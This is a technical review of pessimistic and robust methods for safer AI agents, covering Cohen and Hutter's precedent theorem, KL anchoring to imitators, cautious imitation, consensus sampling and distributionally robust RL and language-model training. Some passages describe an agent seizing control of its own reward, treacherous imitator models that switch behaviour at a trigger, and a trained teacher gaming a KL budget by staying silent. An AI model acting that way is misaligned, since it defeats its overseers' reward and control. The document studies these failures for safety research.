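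The models kept in step 1 form an ambiguity set that changes as the agent learns. Suppose a medical agent has these beliefs, with the remaining 2% spread over other models:

| World-model | Probability | Value of familiar treatment | Value of new combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| B | 30% | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| C | 8% | 0.7 | 0 |

At $\beta = 0.5$ the agent keeps only model A and chooses the new combination. At $\beta = 0.95$ it keeps all three models and chooses the familiar treatment, whose worst case is 0.7. If the draw in step 3 suggests that the mentor would earn 0.9, and the random amount is uniform between 0 and 2, the agent defers with 10% probability.

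Cohen and Hutter prove that the pessimistic policy's value is eventually at least as high as the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring approaches zero. Both results hold with probability 1 for any $\beta$ between 0 and 1, but neither bounds how long this takes. No algorithm can have a regret bound in such a general setting, because the world may contain traps from which the agent can never recover.

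### The precedent theorem

In this theory, an *event* is any set of histories that end in an action. One example is "this action will probably kill everyone soon". Let $\mu$ be the true world and $E$ an event that has never happened. The proof uses a second world-model, $\mu_E$, which is identical to $\mu$ until $E$ happens and gives zero reward forever afterward. The two models make the same predictions until $E$ happens, so no observation before then can make $\mu_E$ less probable relative to $\mu$.

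While $\mu_E$ is in the ambiguity set, any policy that would immediately cause $E$ has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses a different one. If every policy has a worst-case value of zero, the agent defers to the mentor, which lets it continue when an unprecedented event is unavoidable.

The agent always keeps a model whose probability exceeds $1-\beta$. The true world's probability can fall through unlucky observations, but the chance that it ever falls to $1/c$ of its starting value is at most $1/c$. The same applies to $\mu_E$ until $E$ happens, and so

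$$\Pr(\text{the agent is the first to cause } E) \;\le\; \frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)},$$

where $w(\mu_E)$ is the prior probability of $\mu_E$. If this prior is one in a million, keeping the risk below 1% requires a $\beta$ of at least 0.99999999.

The protection covers many events at once. It fails only if the true world's probability falls too far, and a fall too small to remove the protection against one event is also too small to remove it against any event with a larger $w(\mu_E)$. Designers therefore need only some idea of how complex the dangers are, not a list of them.

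Under the theorem, the mentor can still cause $E$, and the agent can make this more likely. Cohen and Hutter consider a mentor who tosses a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and one worth 0.5. At any $\beta$, the agent learns to pick the better action more than half of the time. An observer will eventually be 99% sure that the choices are not fair tosses, which would probably never happen if the mentor made them all. When $\beta$ is high, the theorem implies that the agent almost certainly won't make the choice that brings the observer to 99%. But the agent can bring the observer close to 99%, and an ordinary toss by the mentor can then do the rest. Preventing a dangerous event therefore requires a mentor who is safe in the situations that the agent creates as well as in familiar ones.

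### What the guarantee requires

The proof assumes that the true world is among the agent's models. This is a mild assumption if the models include every computable world, but then nobody can carry out the calculations. A set small enough to make the agent tractable probably omits the true world, in which case the proof no longer applies.

The required $\beta$ depends on $w(\mu_E)$, which nobody knows. Under a prior that favors short programs, each extra bit needed to describe the event roughly halves $w(\mu_E)$. For an event that takes 100 extra bits, a risk below 1% requires $1-\beta$ to be less than about $8 \times 10^{-33}$, even if the agent is otherwise almost certain how the world works. Letting the mentor act at first can raise the probability of the true world, but it doesn't change the ratio between the probabilities of $\mu_E$ and $\mu$.

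Cohen and Hutter expect a 99% pessimistic agent to outperform human mentors, because people often overlook patterns that are 99% likely to be real. The theorem may require far more pessimism than that. In a post also called *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen writes that he doesn't know how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough for us to be confident of its safety. He adds that the theorem covers only events that an action causes immediately. "This action will eventually cause $E$" is also an event, but it may be too complex for the agent's models to represent.

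Cohen thinks that a lower $\beta$ could prevent an important failure, in which an agent takes control of its own reward. Suppose people in an office reward an agent by typing a number. The agent might believe that its reward depends on how satisfied they are, or on which keys someone presses. A pessimistic agent that takes both possibilities seriously has no reason to seize the keyboard, because doing so would earn little if reward depends on satisfaction. The paper presents this as an informal argument, and it works only if the agent gives the satisfaction model enough probability to keep considering it.

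To make pessimism tractable, Cohen suggests training an adversary to search for a simple world-model that fits past observations but makes the agent's plan look bad. The adversary would have to find the relevant model every time, because the agent has no protection against a danger that the search misses.

### Anchoring to an imitation

Developers usually penalize KL divergence from a reference model that has learned to imitate human text. Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024) that staying close to an imitation can be much less safe than staying close to the people it imitates.

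One reason is that KL divergence has no triangle inequality, so two policies can both be close to a third and still be infinitely far from each other. Suppose a trusted person never takes some harmful action, while the imitator gives it a probability of 1%. The divergence of the person from the imitator is only 0.01 nats, so the imitation looks excellent. A new policy that takes the action 10% of the time is 0.14 nats from the imitator but infinitely far from the person. Training an imitator normally makes only the divergence of the person from the imitator small.

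The main theorem, which concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, shows why this matters in unfamiliar situations. The imitator gives some prior probability to every computable account of how its demonstrator behaves, and more to those with shorter programs. Suppose all its data come from before 2030. One account is that the demonstrator will go on behaving as before. Another is that the demonstrator will do so until 2030 and then do whatever maximizes a certain score. Both fit the data perfectly, so the imitator still gives the second some probability, however absurd it is.

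If the switch adds $\Delta$ bits to the program, the imitator gives the new behavior a share of at least about $2^{-\Delta}$. A policy that adopts this behavior in 2030 is therefore at most about $\Delta$ bits, or $0.69\Delta$ nats, from the imitator (13.9 nats for 20 bits). This bound doesn't grow with how long the policy continues the behavior. Cohen and colleagues show that, up to an additive constant, $\Delta$ depends on the complexity of the score, the complexity of the triggering event and a number related to the target value, so it doesn't depend on how safe the demonstrators were.

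More data helps very slowly. It turns some possible triggers into familiar events, but simple triggers remain because the complexity of the simplest event that has yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Limiting total variation, another common distance, does not solve the problem. Under such a limit, only the actions that maximize the score become more likely, even if the reference is a perfect copy of a trusted person.

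The danger in this argument comes from optimizing against the imitator, since sampling from it would rarely produce the strange behavior. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, dispute six arguments that an advanced imitator of humans would itself threaten humanity with extinction.

### A teacher that stopped replying

Cohen and colleagues tested parts of the argument with Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight language model much weaker than current ones. The base model played a student in a written conversation, and a trained agent played the teacher. The agent received more reward when a separate program rated the student's replies as more positive. They limited the agent's total KL divergence from the same base model to 10 or 20 nats over each 256-token conversation, instead of applying a penalty.

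With a budget of 20 nats, the agent used much of it early to establish a pattern in which the teacher said nothing and the student replied with nothing. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5 out of 1. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for more replies. Continuing the pattern then used very little of the budget, because the base model predicted more silence. With 10 nats, the agent used almost its whole budget on the same strategy but couldn't always keep the conversation empty.

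Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared pairs of conversations. The percentages show how often it chose the first of the two teachers:

| Teachers compared | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat agent and base model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10-nat agent and base model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20-nat agent and 10-nat agent | 17.7% | 14.3% |

In longer conversations with the same total budget, the 10-nat agent gave empty replies about as often as in shorter ones, and the 20-nat agent gave them more often. A small divergence per token therefore provides little assurance of safety, because an agent can use its budget on one early change with lasting effects.

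With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always show a behavior that the base model shows in about one of every 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubt that teachers repeatedly say nothing that often in real conversations, and infer that the agent was further from the human data than from the base model. This is plausible, but nobody measured the distance from the human data, and the 10-nat agent was not always silent.

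The experiment shows that an optimizer can turn an imitator toward simple behavior with only a modest KL divergence from its original policy. It does not test whether policies with nearly maximal reward tend to be simple *because* they maximize reward, since silence is simple anyway and happened to score well here. The researchers also did not vary how unfamiliar the situation was, and the results do not show that an optimizer would find a catastrophic strategy after an unprecedented event.

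### Taking the lowest plausible probability

The proposed repair is to anchor to a more cautious imitator, described by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. It keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator uses the remainder to ask the demonstrator for help. Take three plausible models and three actions:

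| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| Model B | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Model C | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Cautious imitator | 60% | 15% | 0% |

The imitator asks for help 25% of the time. An ordinary Bayesian imitator would average the models and give action 3 some probability, but here a single plausible model is enough to exclude it.

The set contains every model whose probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined probability of itself and all models ranked above it. If $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the true model's prior, the true model stays in the set forever with probability at least $1-\delta$. The cautious imitator then never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator would. Since smaller reference probabilities mean a larger divergence, every policy $\pi$ satisfies

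$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \text{demonstrator}) \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \text{cautious imitator}).$$

A limit on the right-hand side therefore also limits the distance from the demonstrator, so the policy can never do anything the demonstrator would certainly never do. For things the demonstrator does very rarely, the guarantee is no better than any other KL limit.

The main cost is the number of requests for help. If $\theta_t$ is the probability of asking at step $t$, $|\mathcal{A}|$ the number of actions and $w$ the true model's prior, then

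$$\mathbb{E}\left[ \sum_t \theta_t^3 \right] \;\le\; \frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{\alpha^3} \left( \frac{24}{w} + 12 \right).$$

The sum is finite, so requests must become rarer, but the bound can be very large. With two actions, $w = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the bound is about $5 \times 10^{15}$, so the imitator could make a request at each of the first few quadrillion steps without exceeding it.

The imitator did much better in a toy problem. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda simulated a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, with 531,441 possible models of her choices. They ran the simulation 20 times for 32,768 steps each, and clients made requests in about 12,000 steps per run. The imitator asked for help about 487 times per run, or on roughly 4% of requests, and no client quit. The theorem's bound for this problem is about $2 \times 10^{50}$ if every model has the same prior.

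These models were simple and included the true one, and realistic models of people might be much harder to work with. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised this problem in the discussion of Michael Cohen's post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021). Suppose many wrong models imitate a person faithfully, except that each recommends something catastrophic at a different moment. The imitator may then have to ask for help at each of those moments. Christiano thought there was a significant chance that such models could have $2^{100}$ times the prior probability of the true one, which could make the number of requests unworkable.

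Cohen replied that a treacherous model has to both predict what the person would do and decide when to deviate, so he expected the honest model to be simpler. Christiano answered that part of a program isn't always simpler than the whole, since a short program can generate a complicated one and then run it. Vanessa Kosoy sketched an algorithm that asks for help only when the wrong models have enough combined probability to change the answer. Christiano agreed that this settled the number of requests when the person is deterministic, but the ratio of wrong models to the true one still matters, and nobody knows how large it is for a realistic prior.

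The cautious imitator also had no tractable version when Cohen and colleagues proposed it as an anchor. They suggest that an ensemble of models might be a step in the right direction, but hesitate to recommend one where a catastrophe is possible. As with ensembles of reward models, the members could all share a mistake.

### Asking for agreement, or for help

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, offer a related method that can run on existing models. It assumes that at least $s$ of $k$ models are safe, without knowing which ones. The algorithm draws a response from a randomly chosen model and accepts it with probability

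$$\frac{\text{average of the } s \text{ lowest probabilities that the models give it}}{\text{average of all } k \text{ probabilities}}.$$

If the algorithm rejects a response, it tries again, and after $R$ rejections it returns nothing. Suppose there are three models, two of them safe. If they give a response probabilities of 2%, 3% and 4%, the algorithm accepts it 83% of the time. If one model gives it 90% and the others give it 0.001% each, the algorithm accepts it about once in 30,000 times.

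For any set of harmful outputs, the algorithm's total risk is at most $R$ times the average risk of the $s$ safest models, so, as with the precedent theorem, nobody has to define the harm. Suppose two of three models are safe, and each produces a certain kind of harmful output once in a million times. At $R = 50$, the algorithm produces it at most 50 times in a million, whatever the third model does. The algorithm also has to return something often enough to be useful. If the two safe models' distributions overlap by 20%, it returns nothing at most $0.9^R$ of the time, or about 0.5% at $R = 50$.

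Kalai and colleagues tested the algorithm on 30 image prompts using three image sources, one of which hid a fictitious credit card number in its pictures. The algorithm never returned such a picture. It abstained on 37% of prompts at $R = 1$ and on none at $R = 4$. The test was easy because the bad source assigned its own pictures a probability of 1 and the other sources assigned them a probability near 0. With only 30 prompts, the true failure rate could still be as high as 12%.

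The algorithm might almost always return nothing when asked for long texts, because two harmless language models may word the same answer differently, and their overlap can shrink exponentially with length. The bound also applies to only one prompt at a time, and risks can add up over repeated use. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) calls this control of risk partial and proposes a version of the algorithm that excludes models it identifies as unsafe for a task.

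Other researchers give up some generality. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) uses a similar set of plausible theories to bound the probability that an action causes harm, but someone must first define harm. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) continue the theoretical work on safer agents in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*.

Some reliance on a mentor seems unavoidable. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that in general an algorithm must either query its mentor constantly or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that standard online methods can learn, an algorithm exists whose query rate and regret both approach zero.

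*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2026) extends this to sequential problems with irreversible mistakes and infinitely many states. The agent can apply what it learns in one state to similar states, so it doesn't need to ask about each one. This requires a measure of similarity that reflects danger. For example, if two patients have nearly identical records but only one is allergic to penicillin, treating that patient based on the mentor's advice about the other could be fatal.

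## What does an ambiguity set protect against?

A mentor can help only if someone is available who knows what to do. *Distributionally robust optimization* (DRO) requires no mentor, but its designer has to decide in advance how far the world might differ from the data. Let $\hat P$ be the distribution of recorded cases $z$, and let $f(\pi, z)$ be the result of using policy $\pi$ on case $z$. DRO chooses

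$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi} \; \min_{Q \in \mathcal{U}} \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim Q}\left[ f(\pi, z) \right], \qquad \mathcal{U} = \{ Q : D(Q, \hat P) \le \rho \}.$$

The distance $D$ determines the shape of the ambiguity set, and the radius $\rho$ determines its size. A policy's worst-case value is its lowest value under any distribution in the set. If the true distribution belongs to the set, this is a lower bound on the policy's real value.

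### Reweighting outcomes and moving them

Suppose a hospital scores each patient from 0 (death) to 10 (full recovery). Under one treatment, 80% of the recorded patients scored 10 and 20% scored 5, so the mean is 9. A *divergence ball* limits the KL or chi-squared divergence from these records. The adversary can then change how common the recorded scores are but cannot add a new one, because giving any probability to an unrecorded score makes the divergence infinite. A *Wasserstein ball* limits the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn the recorded distribution into the adversary's.

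| Ambiguity set | Radius | A worst distribution | Worst mean | Highest possible death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.105 nats | 60% score 10, 40% score 5 | 8 | 0% |
| Chi-squared | 0.25 | 60% score 10, 40% score 5 | 8 | 0% |
| Wasserstein | 1 point | 80% score 10, 20% score 0 | 8 | 20% |

All three sets have the same worst-case mean, but only the Wasserstein ball includes distributions in which some patients die. A larger KL radius would not change this. Above 1.61 nats, the adversary can already give every patient a score of 5, so increasing the radius further does not make the result any worse.

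The Wasserstein ball's own weakness is that someone has to choose the distances. If the hospital scored death as −100 instead of 0, the distance from 5 to death would be 105 points, and a radius of 1 would allow a death rate of at most about 1%. Wasserstein balls also need a lot of data when each case has many features. With ten features and $n$ records, the distance between the recorded and true distributions can shrink as slowly as $n^{-1/10}$, so halving it can take about 1,000 times as many records. A ball large enough to contain the true distribution may then be too large to be useful.

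### From a set of distributions to one number

A computer can't try every distribution in a KL ball, but it doesn't have to. For an outcome $X$,

$$\min_{\mathrm{KL}(Q \| \hat P) \le \rho} \mathbb{E}_Q[X] \;=\; \max_{\eta > 0} \left\{ -\frac{1}{\eta} \ln \mathbb{E}_{\hat P}\left[ e^{-\eta X} \right] - \frac{\rho}{\eta} \right\}.$$

The right-hand side, called the *dual*, requires a search over only one number, $\eta$. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (Jin, Hu and Paschalidis, 2026) gives a short proof of the equivalent formula for losses. The proof replaces the limit on divergence with a penalty of $1/\eta$ per nat. For a given $\eta$, multiplying each recorded probability by $e^{-\eta X}$ and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives the worst distribution. The last step is to find the $\eta$ at which this distribution's divergence from the recorded one is exactly $\rho$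 nats.

In the hospital example, $\eta$ is about 0.196. This value multiplies the odds of a score of 5 by 2.67, from 1:4 to 2:3, and the formula gives $8.53 - 0.53 = 8$. The dual is also the Donsker–Varadhan bound on harm under a KL limit, with the best $\lambda$.

For a chi-squared ball, the worst mean is the recorded mean minus $\sqrt{\rho}$ standard deviations, as long as this doesn't require giving any outcome a negative weight. Here that gives $9 - 0.5 \times 2 = 8$.

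Both formulas give more weight to the worst recorded outcomes. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) shows that protecting a model against shifts within a divergence ball is equivalent to controlling its performance on the hardest recorded cases. This protection often lowers average performance, but only slightly if extreme losses are rare. If the shift that occurs isn't close to the worst case, a robust model may do no better than an ordinary one.

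### Robust Markov decision processes

When decisions come in sequence, the adversary can choose the next-state probabilities for every state–action pair from a set $\mathcal{U}(s,a)$. Wang, Xiong and Zou (2023), in *Achieving the Asymptotically Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning*, credit Iyengar, Nilim and El Ghaoui, and Wiesemann and colleagues with showing that the best worst-case value is the only solution of the *robust Bellman equation*:

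$$V(s) = \max_a \left\{ r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{p \in \mathcal{U}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\, V(s') \right\}.$$

The inner minimum is the same kind of problem as the hospital example. If an action leads to a state worth 10 in 80% of the records and to a state worth 5 in the rest, a KL radius of 0.105 nats lowers the average next value from 9 to a worst-case average of 8. An algorithm can start with any guess for $V$, apply the right-hand side to every state, and repeat. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so at $\gamma = 0.99$ about 460 rounds reduce it to at most 1% of its original size.

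This works because the adversary's choice for one state–action pair does not restrict its choices for the others, a condition called *rectangularity*. The algorithm can therefore solve a small, separate problem for each pair. Without rectangularity, making one state worse might require making another better, and the adversary's best compromise would depend on the whole policy. Wang, Xiong and Zou note that some earlier offline methods used sets for which finding the best policy can be NP-hard, so they had to rely on approximations without guarantees.

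But independence also allows combinations of probabilities that nobody thinks are possible. Suppose the body absorbs a drug with the same unknown probability, between 30% and 70%, at each of two stages of treatment. The first stage goes well if the body absorbs the drug, and the second goes well if it does not. The expected number of stages that go well is then 1, whatever the probability. A rectangular adversary chooses 30% for the first stage and 70% for the second, so the worst-case expected number is 0.6.

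The excess pessimism grows with the number of steps. Suppose a treatment has ten stages, each with a 10% risk of a complication, except that one unknown stage might have a risk of 20%. The chance of avoiding all complications is at least 31%. If the adversary can raise the risk to 20% at every stage, the worst case falls to 11%. Planning for that case may mean giving up a good treatment to guard against a combination of risks that can't occur.

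### Two meanings of the radius

A designer may choose the radius to allow for sampling error. The set then contains the models that could plausibly have produced the records, and it shrinks as records accumulate. The radius may instead represent how much the world could change after the data were collected, in which case collecting more records beforehand does not reduce it. *Causality-oriented robustness* (2023), for example, treats the radius as a parameter for the strength of the shift between training and use.

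Wang, Xiong and Zou use the first kind. They show that DRO alone, with no separate penalty on rewards, can solve offline reinforcement learning problems when the data cover the comparator policy. They start with a set that contains the true model with high probability. With $S$ states, a coverage ratio of $C$ and an allowed error of $\varepsilon$, this method needs about

$$\frac{S^2 C}{(1-\gamma)^4 \varepsilon^2}$$

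records, apart from logarithmic factors. They then use a smaller set and, when the dataset is large enough, reach the best possible rate of $SC/((1-\gamma)^3 \varepsilon^2)$. With 713 states, $C = 2$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and an error of 1% of the largest possible value, this reduces the requirement from about 100 trillion records to the earlier figure of 1.4 billion.

The smaller set only has to make the worst-case value fall below the true value, or almost below it, even if the set doesn't contain the true model. This is much easier than containing the true model because the algorithm needs only the average value of the next state, not all 713 next-state probabilities. With $n$ records, the total error in the probabilities can be on the order of $\sqrt{S/n}$, whereas the error in one average shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$. Wang, Xiong and Zou's smaller set therefore works well for scarce data, but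 it doesn't identify the environments where the policy can be safely deployed.

Blanchet, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, study problems that involve both scarce data and a changing world. A robot that learns in a simulator has to cope with a finite number of simulated runs, and also with the difference between the simulator and the real world. Their policy solves

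$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{M \in \mathcal{C}} \; \min_{M' \in \mathcal{U}(M)} J_{M'}(\pi),$$

where $\mathcal{C}$ contains models that fit the records and $\mathcal{U}(M)$ contains the changed versions of model $M$ that the designer wants to allow for.

The earlier clinic, with 60% recoveries among 1,000 patients on treatment A and 75% among four patients on treatment B, illustrates why both are necessary. Suppose the clinic plans to use its choice at another hospital, where either recovery rate could be 10 percentage points lower:

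| Recovery rate | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| After allowing for sampling error | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| After allowing for the new hospital | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| After allowing for both | 0.46 | 0.04 |

If a clinic allows only for differences at the new hospital, it picks B based on four patients. If it allows only for sampling error, it picks A but relies on a bound of 0.56, which is too high if the new hospital's rate is 0.52. With 100,000 patients on A, the margin for sampling error would shrink to 0.004, but the allowance for the new hospital would still be 0.10.

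Blanchet and colleagues prove that for several classes of model, the gap between the learned policy's worst-case value and the best possible worst-case value shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of recorded episodes. The data must cover the situations the best robust policy would meet in both the original world and the changed ones. If 1% of patients in the records need intensive care but 10% do in a changed world, such patients are ten times rarer in the records than in that world. The guarantee concerns the worst case, so the policy could still be worse than the baseline in the world that actually occurs.

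### How the three forms of pessimism connect

The margins that offline algorithms subtract are worst cases over models. Suppose an action has $n$ records and the values of the recorded next states have a mean of $\bar V$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The worst mean over a chi-squared ball of radius $c/n$ is

$$\bar V - \sigma \sqrt{\frac{c}{n}},$$

again provided that no weight becomes negative. With $c = 4$, this is two standard errors below the mean. For 100 patients with a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 2, it is 8.6. Subtracting 0.4 for uncertainty and assuming the worst distribution in the ball are therefore the same calculation.

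The match isn't perfect when records are very scarce. If an action has one record, the standard deviation is zero and the ball contains only the recorded outcome, whatever its radius, whereas a margin of $1/\sqrt{n}$ would be at its largest. Algorithms that use variance usually add a second term that depends only on the number of records.

A KL penalty on a policy is also a worst case, but over rewards. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, prove this for sequences of decisions and for a family of divergences. For a single decision and a penalty of strength $\beta$, the result is

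$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \min_{\Delta} \left\{ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r - \Delta] \;:\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\left[ e^{\Delta/\beta} \right] \le 1 \right\},$$

where $\Delta(y)$ is the amount that the adversary subtracts from the reward of response $y$. The proof uses the Donsker–Varadhan bound once more. It limits the average of $\Delta$ under the policy to $\beta\, \mathrm{KL}$, and the adversary reaches this limit with

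$$\Delta(y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}.$$

The adversary therefore lowers the reward of every response that training made more likely and raises the reward of every response it made less likely. In the earlier example, the reference gives one response 1% of the time, and that response has a reward of 1 while all others have a reward of 0. At $\beta = 0.2$, the best policy gives it 60% of the time. The adversary subtracts 0.82 from its reward and adds 0.18 to all the others. Every response then has a reward of 0.18, so the policy can't gain by changing. The policy earns at least 0.18 under any reward in the adversary's set.

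This guarantee does not cover the main danger in overoptimization, a reward model whose only mistake is to overrate some responses. The adversary may lower one reward only if it raises others, so the set excludes the true reward in this case. For example, suppose the rare response is worthless and the reward model is right about the others. The policy then earns 0, but the true reward lies outside the set because the average of $e^{\Delta/\beta}$ would be 2.47, above the limit of 1.

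The size of the set also has nothing to do with how much evidence supports the reward. The adversary can subtract at most $\beta \ln(1/p)$ from a response with reference probability $p$. At $\beta = 0.2$, the limit is 0.92 for a response that the reference gives 1% of the time, and 2.76 for one that it gives once in a million times. These limits are the same whether people have compared the response with others a thousand times or never. The three forms share some mathematics, then, but their adversaries change different things:

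| Form of pessimism | What the adversary changes | What determines the size of the set |
|---|---|---|
| Margin for error in offline learning | The estimated consequences of each action | The number of records |
| KL penalty | The reward of each response | The penalty's strength and the reference probabilities |
| Ambiguity set for environment shift | The cases or next states that the policy meets | The designer's judgment of what might change |

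A developer who increases $\beta$ therefore isn't preparing a chatbot for new kinds of users.

### Tests on real shifts

A worst-case guarantee for environment shift depends on whether real changes fall inside the set. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied changes between places and years in five datasets about people and traffic in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*. The tasks included predicting whether someone earns more than \$50,000 and whether a taxi ride takes over 30 minutes. They tried 200 settings of each of 22 methods for each pair of original and new populations, more than 86,000 configurations in all. Five of the methods were forms of DRO.

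A population can change in two ways. It may contain a different mix of people, or people with the same recorded features may have different outcomes. Research on robust prediction has concentrated on the first kind of change. But the second kind accounted for over half of the fall in accuracy in 87% of the 169 pairs where accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. The figure is 80% in the paper's introduction. The researchers suspect that the data omit important features.

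DRO did well in three of the seven settings they examined closely and poorly in the others. No method ranked consistently high. Ensembles of decision trees were competitive in six settings, but their accuracy fell about as much under shift as that of other methods, so they apparently did well because they fitted the original population better. In a test of more than 340,000 configurations on eight datasets, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt had also found that tree methods perform well on subgroups compared with methods designed for robustness.

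These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the ambiguity set. Liu and colleagues used neural networks for DRO, so tree ensembles might have done better because of the type of model. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023, last revised August 2025) expands the study to eight datasets, 172 pairs, 45 methods and 90,000 configurations. Robust methods again did no better than ordinary ones. The type of model and its tuning affected performance more than the choice of ambiguity set or radius did.

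A divergence ball can include changes in the outcomes of similar people, so its shape does not prevent DRO from protecting against them, but it also includes many other changes. If the share of high earners falls from 80% to 40% in every group, the chi-squared divergence is 1. A ball of that radius also allows the adversary to discard half of the records and double the weight of the rest. Training against the hardest half of the original records may do little to prepare a model for the actual change. Consistent with this, DRO improved considerably when Liu and colleagues chose its settings using data from the new population.

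Finding out what has changed can help more. When the researchers applied an income model from California to Puerto Rico, its accuracy fell by 10.3 points, and 89% of the fall came from different outcomes for similar people. The largest differences were among college-educated people in occupations such as management and education. The researchers guessed that language mattered and added a measure of English proficiency, which reduced the fall to 2.1 points. The same measure made no significant difference when they applied the model to South Dakota. In another test, adding 250 records from Puerto Rico to the training data improved accuracy more when the records came from the group with the largest differences than when they were chosen at random.

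*Causality-oriented robustness* describes a more formal use of such knowledge, in which the ambiguity set contains only the distributions that particular causal changes would produce. Such a set can be smaller than a ball that allows equally large shifts, but it protects against the right changes only if the causal assumptions are correct.

### Robust training of language models

Jin, Hu and Paschalidis apply DRO to the segments of a language model's responses. Their method, DRTO, divides each response where the model was unsure of the next word, calculates an average training loss for each segment, and gives more weight to segments with high losses. It modifies an existing method called RTO, which rewards individual tokens (words or parts of words). The researchers trained one model with 8 billion parameters on 10,000 mathematics examples and another on 5,000 programming prompts. The table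 shows the percentage of test problems that the models solved:

| Test | RTO | Chi-squared DRTO | KL DRTO | Ordinary supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 73.2 | 78.7 | 77.3 | 61.4 |
| Same problems in Spanish | 66.0 | 66.8 | 67.6 | 63.6 |
| Competition mathematics | 18.0 | 22.4 | 18.8 | 17.4 |
| Graduate-level science | 26.3 | 27.3 | 26.3 | 24.8 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 87.8 | 88.4 | 85.4 | 84.8 |
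| MBPP (programming) | 60.6 | 69.0 | 70.2 | 69.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 37.8 | 40.0 | 40.5 | 40.5 |

Neither robust version did worse than RTO on any mathematics or science test. But the gains don't fit the pattern expected if protection against shift were the main benefit. The largest mathematics gain was on the problems closest to the training data, and the gain on the Spanish versions was small. RTO was unusually weak on MBPP, where supervised training beat it by nearly as much as DRTO did. Each result comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be chance.

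Other comparisons suggest that the ambiguity set explains only part of the improvement. When Jin and colleagues treated each response as one segment, both versions scored 18.6% on competition mathematics, close to RTO's 18.0%. When they removed the token rewards and kept the segments, the scores fell to 14.2% and 15.8%. The adversary can reweight segments of responses to the training prompts, but it can't introduce a Spanish prompt, so the theorem gives no guarantee for Spanish. Jin and colleagues state that they have no formal guarantees against worst-case safety failures.

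*Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (Sahu and Wells, 2026) tests a shift in what people want. It starts from REBEL, which fits changes in the policy's log-probabilities to differences in reward between pairs of responses. The robust versions minimize the worst average fitting error over a Wasserstein, KL or chi-squared ball. In a controlled test, Sahu and Wells trained a small model on a reward that gave 10% of its weight to one emotion and 90% to another, then tested it with weights from 0 to 100%. The ordinary methods' reward fell steadily as the weights moved away from those used in training, while the chi-squared version was the most stable.

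They also trained two Llama models on one set of prompts and tested them on HH-RLHF, a separate collection of human choices between responses. The score is the percentage of pairs in which training increased the model's preference for the response that people had chosen:

| Method | 1B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.1 ± 1.6 | 72.9 ± 1.4 |
| REBEL | 73.8 ± 1.5 | 75.0 ± 1.4 |
| Wasserstein REBEL | 76.1 ± 1.4 | 76.9 ± 1.2 |
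| KL REBEL | 76.4 ± 1.3 | 77.3 ± 1.1 |
| Chi-squared REBEL | 77.3 ± 1.2 | 78.0 ± 1.1 |

This is better evidence for robust training than the tabular studies provide, because every robust version improved on REBEL for both models and the test data came from a different source. But the gains are only 2 to 3.5 points, and the score measures how the models rank existing responses, not whether people would prefer the responses the models write.

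The programs also differ from the ambiguity sets in the theory. For the Wasserstein ball, Sahu and Wells add a penalty on how quickly the loss changes when the data change slightly, which approximates the worst case only for a small radius. For the KL ball, they fix the number that corresponds to $1/\eta$ in the dual instead of the radius. In the hospital example, the $\eta$ that gives a radius of 0.105 nats would give 0.46 nats if the lower score were 0 instead of 5. The radius therefore varies from batch to batch, and nobody has chosen it to match an expected change in users.

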